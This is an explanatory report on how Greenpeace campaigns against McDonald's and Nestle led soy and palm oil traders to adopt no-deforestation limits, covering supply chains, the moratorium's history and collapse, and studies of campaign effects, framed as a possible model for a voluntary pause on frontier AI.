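# The Amazon Soy Moratorium and palm oil's no-deforestation pledges: how brand campaigns won industry-wide limits, and whether the method could pause frontier AI

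## Soy, palm oil and the companies between farm and shop

The Amazon Soy Moratorium was an agreement among the companies that buy soybeans in Brazil not to buy or finance soy from Amazon rainforest land cleared after a fixed date. It began in July 2006, and no law required it. The companies acted after the environmental campaign group Greenpeace linked Amazon soy to the chicken that McDonald's sold in Europe. Campaigns against other food brands over palm oil followed, and from 2013 most of the large palm oil traders promised to stop buying from newly cleared forest and peatland. A company's promise not to buy goods from newly cleared forest, even if the clearing was legal, is called a zero-deforestation commitment.

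In both industries, campaigners got competing companies to accept much the same limit without legislation. That makes soy and palm oil a useful test for a proposed voluntary pause in building frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). But how the agreements worked depended a good deal on the details of the two crops. Shoppers rarely see either one, for instance, because most soy reaches them as meat from animals fed on it, and palm oil is one ingredient among many in a packaged product.

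### From an Amazon field to a chicken nugget

Greenpeace's *Eating Up the Amazon* (2006), the report behind the campaign, traces one soy supply chain from end to end. The chain starts at Lavras Farm, 20 km outside the river port of Santarém, in Pará state. In October 2004 the two brothers who ran the farm contracted to supply Cargill, a US company, with 600 tonnes of soy by the end of July 2005. Such farms deliver their beans to a silo for drying and storage, and Cargill had an estimated 13 silos in the Amazon.

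Cargill is a trader, a company that buys crops from farms or mills, stores, processes and ships them, and sells them to food and feed makers. Soy traders in Brazil also financed farmers, advancing them seed, fertilizer and chemicals and taking payment in soy at harvest. An agreement that covered finance as well as purchases therefore affected farmers both before planting and after the harvest.

Less than 10% of the soy at Santarém came from the surrounding region. The largest part came from Mato Grosso and Rondônia through another Cargill terminal, at Porto Velho. Ships carried 787,000 tonnes of soy out of Santarém in 2005, 52% of it to the Netherlands and 31% to the United Kingdom. Most of the British share landed at Liverpool. Soy went from Cargill's terminal there to Sun Valley, a Cargill-owned poultry company with its own feed mill near Hereford. Brazilian soy made up a quarter of the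 feed for Sun Valley's chickens. The company made the chickens into nuggets and sandwich patties, and it supplied half the chicken products that McDonald's used in Europe.

This chain was unusually simple because one company controlled every stage between the Amazon silo and the finished nugget. More often, a crusher presses the beans into oil and meal and sells the meal to a feed company. The feed company then sells feed to a livestock farmer, who sells animals to a slaughterhouse, which sells meat to a supermarket. Beans from many farms mix along the way. Greenpeace could show that Cargill bought from Lavras Farm, and that soy from Cargill's Santarém terminal went into McDonald's chickens, but nobody could have traced a particular load of beans from the farm to the chickens.

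The retailers knew even less. Greenpeace contacted 30 European supermarket and fast food chains, and none could say whether the soy in their suppliers' feed came from the Amazon. One large supermarket admitted that it could not trace soy or palm oil to an individual plantation.

### From a plantation to a chocolate bar

Palm oil comes from the fruit of the oil palm, a tree of the wet tropics, and Indonesia produces about half of the world's supply. Gaveau, Locatelli and colleagues (2022), in *Slowing deforestation in Indonesia follows declining oil palm expansion and lower oil prices*, mapped the country's plantations from satellite images. Company-owned industrial plantations, which typically cover several thousand hectares, made up 64% of the planted area in 2019, and smallholders had the other 36%. The Indonesian government defines a smallholding as a planting under 25 hectares, although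 some wealthy individuals own several hundred hectares.

Workers cut the fruit in heavy bunches, which have to reach a mill within a day or two, before the oil starts to spoil, so mills are close to the palms. The mill steams and presses the fruit into crude palm oil. A trader buys this oil from many mills and ships it to a refinery, which removes the color and smell and separates the harder fats from the liquid oil. A confectioner then buys some of those fats for wafer bar fillings or chocolate-flavored coatings. By then, the oil in one tank may have come from a very large number of growers.

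Some of those growers never deal with the mill. A smallholder may sell to a middleman, who resells to whichever mill pays best. Such a grower is an indirect supplier, meaning one that sells to another farm or a middleman rather than to the company that made the commitment. Soy has indirect suppliers too. *Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015) describes how a farmer whose land is under a government embargo for illegal clearing can launder the harvest by passing it to another property or farmer for sale.

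Palm oil already had a sustainability scheme before the brand campaigns began. Growers, traders, manufacturers and environmental groups set up the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil in 2004 to certify plantations against a common standard.

### Why the two crops were clearing forest

In the early 2000s world demand for soy was rising, while suitable new land was scarce in the United States, Western Europe and China. According to *Interactions among Amazon land use, forests and climate* (2008), much of the recent growth in the world's cropland was therefore in the Amazon and in the Cerrado, the savannah to its south and east. Land in the Cerrado was getting more expensive, which pushed growers north, where forest land was much cheaper. *Eating Up the Amazon* quotes a Cargill economist who put land around Santarém at 18 dollars an acre, plus 106 dollars to clear it. Roads and river ports cut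 the cost of getting a harvest to Europe, and traders gave growers credit to pay for planting. After clearing the land, farmers usually grew rice for a year to prepare the soil and then switched to soy.

Gibbs and colleagues found that soy fields in the Amazon expanded by a million hectares between 2001 and 2006. In the two years before the pact, nearly 30% of the new soy area came directly from forest, and the rest replaced pasture or other previously cleared land. After the pact's collapse, Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026), in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium*, put the share from forest at nearly one-third.

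The 30% figure is the share of new soy fields that had just been forest. Soy's share of all Amazon deforestation was a good deal smaller. If the 30% held for the whole period from 2001 to 2006, farmers would have turned about 300,000 hectares of forest directly into soy, whereas the Amazon lost 2.7 million hectares in the single year to August 2004. Most cleared land became cattle pasture. Greenpeace nevertheless called soy the leading cause of deforestation at the time, a claim that would have to rest largely on indirect effects, such as ranchers selling their pasture to soy growers and clearing new land deeper in the forest.

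The pact applied only in the Amazon biome, the rainforest ecosystem itself. The biome is smaller than the "Legal Amazon", an administrative region that also includes a good deal of savannah. A little over half of Mato Grosso, Brazil's largest soy state, is in the biome. Only 5% of Brazil's soy area was in the biome in the 2004–05 season, and over 90% of that was in Mato Grosso. In a later satellite study, *Soy moratorium impacts on soybean and deforestation dynamics in Mato Grosso, Brazil*, Kastens, Brown and colleagues (2017) put the state's share of Amazon soy production at about 85%. The pact's fate therefore depended heavily on Mato Grosso's politics.

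Oil palm needs heat and rain all year, so it grows best where lowland rainforest does. In Indonesia it spread by about 450,000 hectares a year between 1995 and 2015, replacing about 117,000 hectares of forest a year, according to *Spatial–temporal variations in deforestation hotspots in Sumatra and Kalimantan from 2001–2018*. That is roughly a quarter of the new planting, close to the share for Amazon soy. But oil palm accounted for a much larger share of total forest loss than soy did, so a rule on palm oil addressed far more of the deforestation around it. Gaveau and colleagues calculate that Indonesia lost 9.8 million hectares of old-growth forest between 2001 and 2019, and that 32% of this area became oil palm. Most of that 32% was cleared and converted within the same calendar year, so growers were probably not just taking over land that loggers had left behind.

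### What the law allowed and the pact did not

Brazil's Forest Code is the federal law on native vegetation on private land. In the Amazon forest, it generally requires owners to keep 80% of a property forested as a "legal reserve" and allows them to clear the other 20% with a permit.

The pact was stricter than the law about clearing forest for soy. For example, the owner of a 1,000-hectare farm that was entirely forest in July 2008 must by law leave 800 hectares standing and may clear 200. If the owner obtains the permit, clears the 200 hectares in 2012 and plants soy, the soy is legal. But a trader that has signed the pact may not buy the crop, in that year or any later one, because the land was cleared after the pact's cutoff date.

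Now suppose the same owner had already cleared 500 hectares in 2003, before the pact's cutoff. The farm would be 300 hectares short of its legal reserve and in breach of the Forest Code, but the pact would not bar soy from any of the 500 hectares. This second case was more common. Gibbs and colleagues found that only 2% of the soy farms they mapped in Mato Grosso had enough forest left to meet the Code. The owners of Lavras Farm had also cleared too much, 1,718 of the 2,487 hectares they tried to register, when the 20% rule would have allowed about 497.

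Rausch and colleagues estimate that private properties in the Amazon still hold 9.1 million hectares of soy-suitable forest that the owners could legally clear. Existing soy farms, however, have only about 60,000 hectares of forest open to legal clearing, less than 1% of the Amazon's soy area. Where the moratorium was stricter than the law, it therefore affected little land on established farms and mainly restricted people who hoped to open new farms or sell cleared land to soy growers. Many growers still objected to private buyers forbidding what the law permitted.

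The cutoff date took the profit out of new clearing because land cleared after it stays barred from supplying soy, however long the owner waits. The pact's first cutoff was 24 July 2006. The parties later moved it to 22 July 2008 to match a date in the 2012 revision of the Forest Code, as Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020) explain in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*. The change made land cleared in the intervening two years eligible. This was a modest concession, but it may lead farmers to expect another, which would give them a reason to clear land now and wait. Rausch and colleagues make this objection to more recent calls for a 2020 cutoff.

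A rule that covers only some places, products or suppliers can also shift deforestation to those it doesn't cover instead of stopping it, which is called leakage. Heilmayr and colleagues consider several ways the soy pact might have caused leakage. Growers could move their business to the Cerrado, where the pact did not apply. They could buy old pasture inside the Amazon, as the pact encouraged, and displace ranchers who would then clear forest for their cattle. Or they could exploit gaps in the rules and the monitoring. Any such losses have to be subtracted from the forest the pact saved.

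### Twenty years in outline

ABIOVE, the Brazilian Association of Vegetable Oil Industries, represented most of the soy processors and traders. *Traders look to leave Brazil soy moratorium* (Best, 2026) lists Cargill, its American rivals ADM and Bunge, and the meat company JBS among ABIOVE's members. Members of ABIOVE and the grain exporters' association together handled about 90% of Amazon soy. The two associations announced the moratorium as a two-year measure, but it lasted almost twenty years.

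The moratorium's main signatories have left. They began withdrawing in January 2026, when Mato Grosso took tax benefits away from participating companies. Sá Pessoa (2026) reports in *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy* that ABIOVE now refers to the pact in the past tense.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Spring 2006 | Greenpeace publishes *Eating Up the Amazon* and campaigns against McDonald's and Cargill. |
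| July 2006 | ABIOVE and the grain exporters' association announce a two-year ban on buying soy from newly cleared Amazon land. |
| March 2010 | Greenpeace campaigns against Nestlé over the palm oil in its KitKat bars. |
| 2011 | Indonesia's government suspends new oil palm concessions in primary forest and on peatland. |
| 2012 | Brazil revises the Forest Code. The soy pact later takes over July 2008 as its cutoff date. |
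| December 2013 | Wilmar, the largest palm oil trader, adopts a policy of "no deforestation, no peat, no exploitation" (NDPE), which becomes the industry's standard form. |
| 2016 | The parties to the soy pact extend it indefinitely. |
| 2023 | The European Union adopts its Deforestation Regulation (EUDR), which bars listed goods from its market if they come from land deforested after 2020. It later postpones the start. |
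| October 2024 | Mato Grosso passes a law against tax benefits for companies whose environmental buying rules go beyond legal requirements. |
| 1 January 2026 | The law's tax provision takes effect. |
| 5 January 2026 | Mato Grosso's government announces that ABIOVE is leaving the soy pact. |
| 12 August 2026 | Brazil's Supreme Court upholds the state tax laws and also finds the pact constitutional. |

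## How campaigns against McDonald's and Nestlé reached their suppliers

Greenpeace had worked in the Amazon since 1998, and its earlier targets there included illegal logging and the mahogany trade. Accounts differ on when it turned to soy. *Eating Up the Amazon* gives 2004 as the year its staff began to document the industry. Greenpeace's *Soya traders agree moratorium on Amazon deforestation following customer pressure* (2006) describes a three-year investigation, and the Global Nonviolent Action Database, a collection of campaign histories at Swarthmore College, dates the start to 2003. Either way, Greenpeace researched the industry for about two years or more before its first protest.

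### The campaign against McDonald's

The investigators worked from both ends of the supply chain. In Brazil, a satellite mapping team looked for recent clearings and illegal roads, and other staff flew over the sites or visited them. The investigators then used government export data and ship movements to connect the soy regions to European ports. Two senior managers at Sun Valley, Cargill's poultry company, confirmed to Greenpeace where their Brazilian soy came from. In February 2006, the company wrote to a Greenpeace supporter that some of the soy Cargill shipped from Santarém grew around the port.

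No retailer could rule out Amazon soy, so Greenpeace could have targeted almost any of them. *Unlikely green allies* (Mail & Guardian, 2006), a Greenpeace campaigner's account, explains that McDonald's market share made it the obvious first target. McDonald's had also publicly promised not to buy beef from recently cleared rainforest, but the promise did not cover chicken feed, which left the company open to a charge of hypocrisy.

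Greenpeace published the report on 6 April 2006, along with a shorter one about McDonald's and Cargill. The same day, protesters in chicken costumes entered McDonald's restaurants in seven cities in the United Kingdom and chained themselves to the chairs. Others put up pictures of the company's clown mascot holding a chainsaw. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database, Keith Kenny, the senior director of quality assurance at McDonald's Europe, phoned Greenpeace six hours later to negotiate, and the protesters left the restaurants. In a statement that July, McDonald's didn't mention the call but said it "immediately reached out" to suppliers, other companies and other campaign groups.

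Some figures were exaggerated when they were repeated. *Eating Up the Amazon* estimated that soy covered 1.2 million hectares of the Amazon rainforest in the 2004–05 season, regardless of when the land was cleared. Andrade and Richard (2006), in *Greenpeace contends soybean crops cause deforestation in the Amazon*, reported for Brazil's state news agency that growers had converted about 1.1 million hectares of forest in a single season. A Greenpeace press release in May described all 1.2 million hectares as rainforest destroyed to grow soy. Both statements greatly overstated how much forest growers cleared directly for soy, because most new soy fields replaced pasture or other land that was already open.

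McDonald's agreed to take Amazon soy out of its chicken feed. It also joined the campaign against the traders, which Greenpeace says it had not expected. The supermarkets ASDA, Waitrose, Marks & Spencer and Sainsbury's supported the effort too. Sainsbury's said it had been talking to Greenpeace for some time and had helped bring in the British Retail Consortium, the industry's trade association. The retailers asked Cargill to prove that its soy did not come from recently cleared Amazon land. McDonald's had named Cargill its supplier of the year in December 2005.

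### The blockades and the farmers' protest

While its new allies negotiated, Greenpeace targeted Cargill directly. On 29 April, sixty activists blocked a soy shipment at Cargill's terminal in Amsterdam. They came from nine countries, by Greenpeace's count. They chained themselves to the conveyor belt and suction pump that unloaded the beans, and painted "Forest Crime" on the silos.

On 19 May about twenty activists entered the port at Santarém, where climbers from the ship *Arctic Sunrise* tried to occupy the roof and conveyor belts. The protest stopped work for three and a half hours. Video showed Cargill workers shoving protesters and turning high-pressure hoses on them. Police arrested sixteen activists.

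Many local farmers took Cargill's side. Cars and pickup trucks around Santarém carried stickers telling Greenpeace to go home because the Amazon was Brazilian, and forty farmers stormed the *Arctic Sunrise* to harass activists the police were taking away. Cargill denied any connection with the farmers. Two days later, however, more than a thousand people in the town marched with Greenpeace against Cargill. On 22 May activists shut a Cargill-owned factory in France and dumped nearly four tons of soy outside the company's European headquarters in Surrey.

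The blockades probably mattered more for keeping the story in the news while Cargill's customers were asking it questions than for stopping work. A few lost hours are unlikely to have swayed a company of Cargill's size.

### Cargill's reply

Cargill (2006) published a detailed answer in May. It agreed that the Amazon needed protection and that Brazil should end abusive labor, but it rejected Greenpeace's remedy of keeping all commercial soy out of the rainforest. Cargill said Greenpeace wanted it to close the Santarém terminal and about a dozen grain stores in Mato Grosso. The company wrote that soy covered less than 0.6% of the Amazon biome, that more than 23 million people lived in the Amazon, many of them very poor, and that Brazilian law deliberately allowed some farming there. The 0.6% figure is plausible, but the dispute was about soy's expansion, and much of this area was new.

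Cargill had a stronger case about Santarém itself. People had cleared some 300,000 hectares there for rubber and food crops in the late 1800s and early 1900s, and soy occupied about 25,000 hectares of this open land. *Eating Up the Amazon* gives an estimate that growers had converted only 10% of the area's recently cleared land directly to soy. Greenpeace based its case there on indirect effects. It pointed out that yearly deforestation in Santarém and neighboring Belterra had risen from 15,000 to 28,000 hectares between 2002 and 2004, and that soy farmers were displacing smallholders who then cleared land elsewhere. Neither side had measured how much of the increase was due to soy.

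The most awkward point for Greenpeace in Cargill's reply was the claim that demand for soy that was not genetically modified (GM) had pushed production toward the Amazon. Greenpeace had campaigned for years to keep GM soy out of European food. Growers in southern Brazil had since switched to GM varieties, so buyers who wanted conventional beans had a reason to look north, and Santarém was one of the few Brazilian ports that handled only non-GM soy. Greenpeace maintained that Brazil could meet the demand without growing soy in the Amazon. That may well have been true, but it does not answer Cargill's claim about where the demand had pushed production. The food companies that backed the moratorium promised to keep asking for non-GM soy.

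Other parts of the reply were weaker. Cargill wrote that nearly all the soy shipped through Santarém grew in Mato Grosso, outside the Amazon biome, but Greenpeace had traced part of it to Rondônia, which is inside the biome. Cargill also said it had followed every permitting rule for the port. It mentioned a continuing court case over the environmental assessment but left out that Brazil's second-highest court had ruled against the company in February. On slave labor, Cargill said it had asked Greenpeace for documents and received none. But Greenpeace had named farms in its report where inspectors freed workers, and said it had documentary evidence that Cargill bought from some of them.

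Cargill offered to limit its purchases around Santarém, from the next crop on, to growers who complied with the Forest Code or were "actively working toward full compliance". If farms there were anything like those in Mato Grosso, very few met the Code. Most growers would then have qualified only under the second condition, and without it Cargill would have had hardly any suppliers.

### What the traders signed

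At a meeting in May, Cargill refused to stop operating in the Amazon, but later that month it approached Greenpeace to begin talks. On 24 July the two trade associations announced the two-year moratorium, which covered the three big American traders, the French company Dreyfus and Brazil's Amaggi. Traders, growers, campaign groups and the government were to set up a working group to put it into practice.

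Both sides had made large concessions. *Eating Up the Amazon* called for an end to buying any soy from the Amazon biome. The moratorium barred only soy from land cleared after the signing, and Santarém stayed open. In a 2016 retrospective for Greenpeace, its campaigner Paulo Adario described a cutoff of this kind as the group's own proposal, so Greenpeace probably relaxed its position during the talks. The compromise was much easier for traders to accept because they gave up some of their future growth in the Amazon but did not have to drop any existing fields when they signed.

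Greenpeace worried that a two-year moratorium might be a token gesture, and asked for it to continue until Brazil had proper controls. McDonald's said much the same, which gave the traders a reason to keep the agreement going after the protests stopped.

### The KitKat campaign

Greenpeace's main target in palm oil was Sinar Mas, an Indonesian group whose palm oil business, Golden Agri-Resources, was the world's second largest. Like Cargill, it had few customers among the general public. Greenpeace's *Giant Indonesian palm oil company announces plan to halt forest destruction* (2011) lists the steps before the KitKat campaign. Greenpeace published a report on palm oil in November 2007 and began a campaign against Unilever in April 2008. Unilever promised the following month to clean up its supply chain, and in December 2009 it dropped its contract with Sinar Mas. The contract was worth 30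 million euros according to that list, but Greenpeace Canada's *Nestlé drives rainforest destruction* gives 30 million dollars, or 21 million euros. Kraft canceled its own contract in February 2010.

By then Nestlé was an easy company to single out. On 17 March 2010 Greenpeace published a report on Nestlé's palm oil, protested at the company's sites in Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, and released a spoof KitKat advertisement. In it, an office worker unwraps a KitKat and bites into an orangutan's finger, and blood drips onto the keyboard.

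Nestlé said the same day that it had stopped buying from Sinar Mas and replaced it with another supplier, Hornby (2010) reported for Reuters. It added that it had used Sinar Mas oil only in its Indonesian factories, and repeated an earlier goal of using only certified sustainable palm oil by 2015. But palm oil also reached Nestlé through traders, including Cargill. Bustar Maitar, a Greenpeace campaigner in Southeast Asia, told the news agency AFP that Nestlé would still receive Sinar Mas oil from its other suppliers, and that the campaign would continue until this ended.

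Within hours, Nestlé had the video removed from YouTube, which made the campaign much bigger. Supporters complained of censorship and uploaded copies. Greenpeace put the video on another site, where it drew hundreds of thousands of views in a few hours. Greenpeace's *Nestlé continues* describes a second wave of criticism over how the company handled comments on its Facebook page. People posted angry messages there and used an altered KitKat logo that read "killer" as their profile picture. By mid-May, the versions of the video had about 1.5 million views in total.

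The campaign also reached Nestlé's shareholders. Greenpeace (2010) describes how protesters dressed as orangutans met them outside the annual meeting on 15 April, and how activists hidden in the ceiling of the hall dropped down with banners as the meeting began. A fake Wi-Fi network directed shareholders who joined it to the campaign's website.

On 17 May, two months after the campaign began, Nestlé announced a partnership with The Forest Trust, a nonprofit that helps companies check their suppliers. (Greenpeace's later timeline wrongly dates this to April.) Nestlé's published policy required suppliers to obey local law, obtain the consent of local communities, and protect peatlands and forests of high conservation value or high carbon content. Nestlé would audit suppliers in the field and exclude any that broke the rules, but would give technical help to those willing to improve. It expected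 18% of its palm oil to come from sustainable sources in 2010 and 50% by the end of 2011.

Greenpeace accepted this as a victory. Its *Kit Kat maker drops suppliers who wreck orang-utan habitat* (2010) names the bank HSBC, which financed Sinar Mas, as the next target. But in *Nestle Shows its Sweet Side to Greenpeace, Sinar Mas*, Baskoro (2010) quotes the head of plantation crops at Indonesia's agriculture ministry, who said foreign interests controlled the campaign, a complaint the farmers of Santarém had also made.

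### How Golden Agri-Resources gave in

Sinar Mas denied that its plantations damaged the environment and commissioned an audit to prove the point. Golden Agri-Resources published the results in August 2010, and Burger King dropped its contract in September after reading them. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil also criticized the supplier that month.

On 9 February 2011 Golden Agri-Resources (GAR) adopted a Forest Conservation Policy. The company's later *GAR Social and Environmental Policy* (2021) confirms the date and describes the aim as separating palm oil production from deforestation. GAR would stay off peatland and would not plant on land holding more than 35 tonnes of carbon per hectare, a provisional threshold for telling forest from scrub. Harvey (2011), in *Palm Oil Giant Vows To Spare Most Valuable Indonesian Rainforest*, pointed out that the policy still left the company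 free to clear forest of lower conservation value.

The Forest Trust negotiated this agreement too. Its director, Scott Poynton, believed that Nestlé's new buying rules had helped persuade Golden Agri-Resources to negotiate, according to Earthworm Foundation's *The world's second largest palm oil company announces new conservation policy* (2011). Poynton had an interest in saying so, but the order of events fits his account. The company had lost several well-known customers in little over a year, and Nestlé's policy set out exactly what it would have to do to get one of them back. Baskoro (2011) reported in September that Nestlé was buying from the company again after an 18-month break, starting with an order for its Indonesian factory.

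The KitKat campaign was slower than the soy campaign and achieved a narrower result. It took nearly eleven months to win a policy from one grower, while the soy campaign went from protesters in chicken costumes to a rule for almost the whole Amazon soy trade in less than four months. Palm oil had no industry-wide standard until Wilmar and its rivals began adopting theirs in 2013.

### Why the brands gave way first

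Both campaigns began with evidence that tied a familiar product to a particular place. Without it, McDonald's could have told Greenpeace, as other chains did, that feed was a matter for its suppliers. The evidence only had to show a connection that the company could not credibly deny, without tracing individual beans or drops of oil.

The companies Greenpeace chose also stood to lose far more from bad publicity than they would spend on meeting its demands. McDonald's and Nestlé depend on what millions of people think of them, and neither had to clear less land or change its products. Nestlé found a replacement for Sinar Mas's direct shipments by the end of the campaign's first day. Most of the cost of a no-deforestation rule falls on others, mainly landowners who had hoped to clear forest and the traders who would have bought from them.

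After conceding, each brand had its own reasons to press its suppliers. McDonald's could not keep its promise about feed unless Cargill knew where its soy came from, and if McDonald's had been the only company to make such a promise, it might have paid more for feed than its competitors. A rule for the whole industry solved both problems. A group of Cargill's largest customers was also harder for the company to ignore than activists on its roof asking for the same thing.

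Economists call this kind of campaign "private politics", a term from David Baron's work in the early 2000s. Activists put pressure on companies directly instead of trying to change the law. Baron's later work with Daniel Diermeier explains why activists pick highly visible brands, where the same effort does the most damage. The theory also predicts that some companies will make voluntary commitments before anyone campaigns against them, to avoid becoming a target.

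A simple model by Christoph Oberthür shows how the pressure might reduce forest clearing. A farming company clears land until the value of what one more hectare would produce equals the cost of clearing it. That cost is *c* + *ρ*(*M*), where *c* is the physical cost and *ρ*(*M*) is the expected loss from boycotts or canceled contracts, which rises with *M*, campaign groups' monitoring effort. More monitoring makes each new hectare more expensive, so the company clears less and tries to get more from the land it already has. The model assumes that campaigns raise the cost of clearing, so data are needed to test whether they do and by how much.

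### Do such campaigns work in general?

The McDonald's and KitKat campaigns are famous because they succeeded, so they cannot show how often campaigns fail. *Making a Difference* (Oberthür, 2026) tries to measure the average effect of such campaigns in Brazil. The study uses a commercial database of activism to find 169 campaigns about deforestation, aimed at 36 companies that traded soy or beef. It then compares land cover in 3,520 municipalities over two-year periods from 2012 to 2023.

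The study uses a "shift-share" design, which measures each municipality's exposure as the share of its 2011 soy and beef exports that went through companies campaigners later targeted. If one exporter handled 60% of a municipality's exports in 2011 and campaigners later target only that exporter, the municipality's exposure is 0.6. The study fixes the shares at their 2011 values because a targeted company might change where it buys, which would distort the comparison.

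Oberthür estimates that going from no exposure to full exposure preserved forest and savanna equal to 0.515% of a municipality's area over the next two years. In the example, a municipality of 10,000 square kilometers would keep about 31 square kilometers that it would otherwise have lost. The total across all municipalities is 32,275 square kilometers between 2014 and 2023, about the size of Belgium.

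That is the source of the study's headline figure, a reduction of about 19%, which is the land saved as a share of the loss that actually happened. A reduction is usually measured against the loss that would have happened without the campaigns, which makes it about 16%.

The estimate is reliable only if the timing of campaigns was unrelated to other causes of deforestation in the places where the targeted companies bought. This is plausible because investigations take months or years, groups often publish around events such as climate summits, and a typical company in the study bought from about 700 municipalities, so no single place is likely to have prompted a campaign. Two checks also support this. Future campaigns did not predict present deforestation, and campaigns against the same companies over unrelated matters, such as working conditions, had no effect on deforestation.

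However, campaigns became much more common from 2018, as Jair Bolsonaro's government weakened environmental protection and the 2019 fires drew attention to the Amazon. The study accounts for changes that affected all of Brazil equally, and it controls for fines and some other policies. It cannot fully account for other changes that affected the targeted companies' supply regions more than the rest of the country.

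A bigger problem is that the result depends on very few companies. Oberthür writes that no single firm drives it, but the figures in the study's appendix are hard to reconcile with that. Without the meatpacker Minerva, the estimate falls by 72%, from 0.515 to 0.146, and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Without Marfrig, another meatpacker, it falls by 67%. Part of the drop may come from the test itself, because leaving out a company makes the places that supplied it look less exposed than they were. Still, a result that depends this much on two beef companies is weak evidence about campaigns in general.

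With so few companies, chance is also a serious rival explanation. To test this, Oberthür reshuffled the campaign histories among companies 1,000 times and repeated the calculation each time. In 6.2% of the reshuffles, the effect was at least as large as the real one, just above the conventional 5% cutoff. This test is a better guide than the study's usual tests, which give much more certain results but treat thousands of municipalities as largely separate evidence when the campaigns hit only 36 companies.

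But a second method also suggested that campaigns reduced clearing. It tracked municipalities where one exporter handled more than half of the trade, comparing forest loss before and after campaigners first targeted that exporter. Forest loss slowed over the next three years and stayed lower. Together, the results make it more likely than not that campaigns reduced clearing, but the 19% figure is too fragile to rely on.

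The study gives less support to the idea that consumer brands are the best target. Campaigns aimed at investors had a larger estimated effect (0.66) than campaigns aimed at consumers (0.36), although the difference could easily be due to chance. The data begin in 2012, when the soy pact was already in force, so the study measures later pressure on companies, not whether a campaign can create such a pact.

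The effect also varied greatly across Brazil. Campaigns about soy and cattle both had large effects in the Amazon, but neither had a detectable effect in the Cerrado, where the Soy Moratorium did not apply. Oberthür explains the difference by arguing that public pressure works mainly by making companies keep commitments they have already made. But the Cerrado also attracted fewer campaigns, and the data cannot separate the two explanations. The total of 32,275 square kilometers applies the national average to the Cerrado too, so it counts some land there as saved even though the separate estimate for that region found no clear saving.

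## Why a few traders could commit a whole industry

### Many farms, few buyers

Soy and palm oil both pass through a few companies on the way from farm to shop. Brazil's 2017 farm census counted about 236,000 soy farms, according to Oberthür, and nearly three-quarters were smaller than 50 hectares. But five traders handle roughly 60% of the country's soy exports: ADM, Bunge, Cargill, Louis Dreyfus and China's state-owned COFCO. After the traders, the chain widens again to many feed makers, meat companies and supermarkets.

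The traders' position was even stronger in the Amazon because the moratorium's signatories bought about 90% of the region's soy, by Rausch and colleagues' estimate. Greenpeace's *The Amazon Soya Moratorium* (2015) gives a similar figure, 92%, but for the two trade associations' share of all Brazilian soy.

Traders also controlled much of the credit that farmers used to plant. *Eating Up the Amazon* estimated in 2006 that ADM, Bunge and Cargill provided about 60% of soy finance in Brazil.

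The palm oil supply chain is narrowest at the refinery. A few dozen refiners buy from thousands of mills and supply a large number of consumer goods companies, as ten Kate, Kuepper and Piotrowski (2020) explain in *NDPE Policies Cover 83% of Palm Oil Refineries; Implementation at 78%*. Most of the big refiners are also traders. The largest, Singapore's Wilmar, processed or traded more than 45% of the world's palm oil in 2013, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Wilmar commits deforestation free palm oil* (2013). Its share of refining alone is smaller. In April 2020 it had 24% of the refining capacity in Indonesia and Malaysia, where most refineries are, and the four largest refiners together had 47%.

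### Why traders preferred to act together

Concentration in the soy trade made an agreement possible, but traders also needed a reason to join one. If Cargill alone had refused soy from newly cleared land, a farmer with such land would have sold to Bunge instead. Cargill would have lost the crop and paid to check where its other beans came from, and the forest would still have been cleared. If Bunge and the other large traders had refused the same soy, the farmer would have had few places to sell it, and no signatory would have lost supply to another.

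The traders could also refuse soy from newly cleared land and give up hardly any growth, because plenty of other land was available. Between 9.7 and 15 million hectares of soy-suitable land in the Amazon had lost their forest before the 2008 cutoff. Rausch and colleagues report that the Amazon's soy area more than tripled under the moratorium with little direct clearing of forest.

Acting together also made monitoring cheaper. The trading companies paid for the moratorium jointly, according to Greenpeace, and shared one monitoring system. With separate systems, each trader would have had to map the same farms, and a farmer who failed one company's check might have passed another's. Rausch and colleagues warn that company-by-company pledges would probably have the same weakness now that the pact has collapsed. As some companies dropped out, soy from old fields would go to the committed buyers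 and soy from new clearings to everyone else.

A joint refusal still gives each signatory a reason to cheat. Soy from cleared land is likely to be cheap when most buyers reject it, so a trader could profit by buying it quietly. The signatories therefore needed a way to check on one another as well as on farmers. Their coordination later led to the accusation that they had formed a cartel.

### A toy example: whether to clear 100 hectares

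This example uses invented numbers to show how much the share of committed buyers matters to a farmer. Ten silos, each with a different owner, stand along the road from a farm. The first is next to the farm, and the rest follow at 100 km intervals. The silos that refuse soy from newly cleared land are scattered among them at random.

The farmer is thinking of clearing 100 hectares, which would produce 300 tonnes of soy a year. If the first silo takes the crop, the new field earns $12,000 a year after all costs, including a yearly share of the cost of clearing. Trucking costs $10 a tonne for every 100 km, so each refusal that sends the farmer another 100 km to the next silo adds $3,000 a year. If *r* silos refuse and *a* accept, the farmer is turned away *r*/(*a* + 1) times on average before finding a buyer.

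| Silos that refuse | Average number passed | Extra trucking per year | Average yearly gain from clearing | The same, if silos refuse the whole farm's crop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 10 (30%) | 0.375 | $1,125 | $10,875 | $5,250 |
| 6 of 10 (60%) | 1.2 | $3,600 | $8,400 | –$9,600 |
| 9 of 10 (90%) | 4.5 | $13,500 | –$1,500 | –$69,000 |

The last few buyers to join matter much more than the first few. Raising participation from 30% to 60% costs the farmer only $2,475 a year, because there is usually still a willing buyer nearby. Raising it from 60% to 90% costs $9,900 and makes clearing unprofitable on average.

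The final column assumes the farmer also grows soy on 500 hectares of older fields, and that committed buyers refuse everything from a property with new clearing on it. The farmer then has to truck 1,800 tonnes past each committed buyer's silo instead of 300, and even 60% is enough to make clearing not worthwhile. Rausch and colleagues include this whole-property rule among the features any successor to the pact should keep.

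The national or regional share of buyers that refuse a crop can be misleading, because each farmer's choice depends on which buyers operate nearby. In the example, even when nine silos in ten refuse, four farmers in ten will find a willing one among the nearest four and still make money from clearing. But the example leaves out two things that would make clearing less attractive. A lone willing buyer could offer a lower price, and the traders that refuse the crop would also refuse to finance it.

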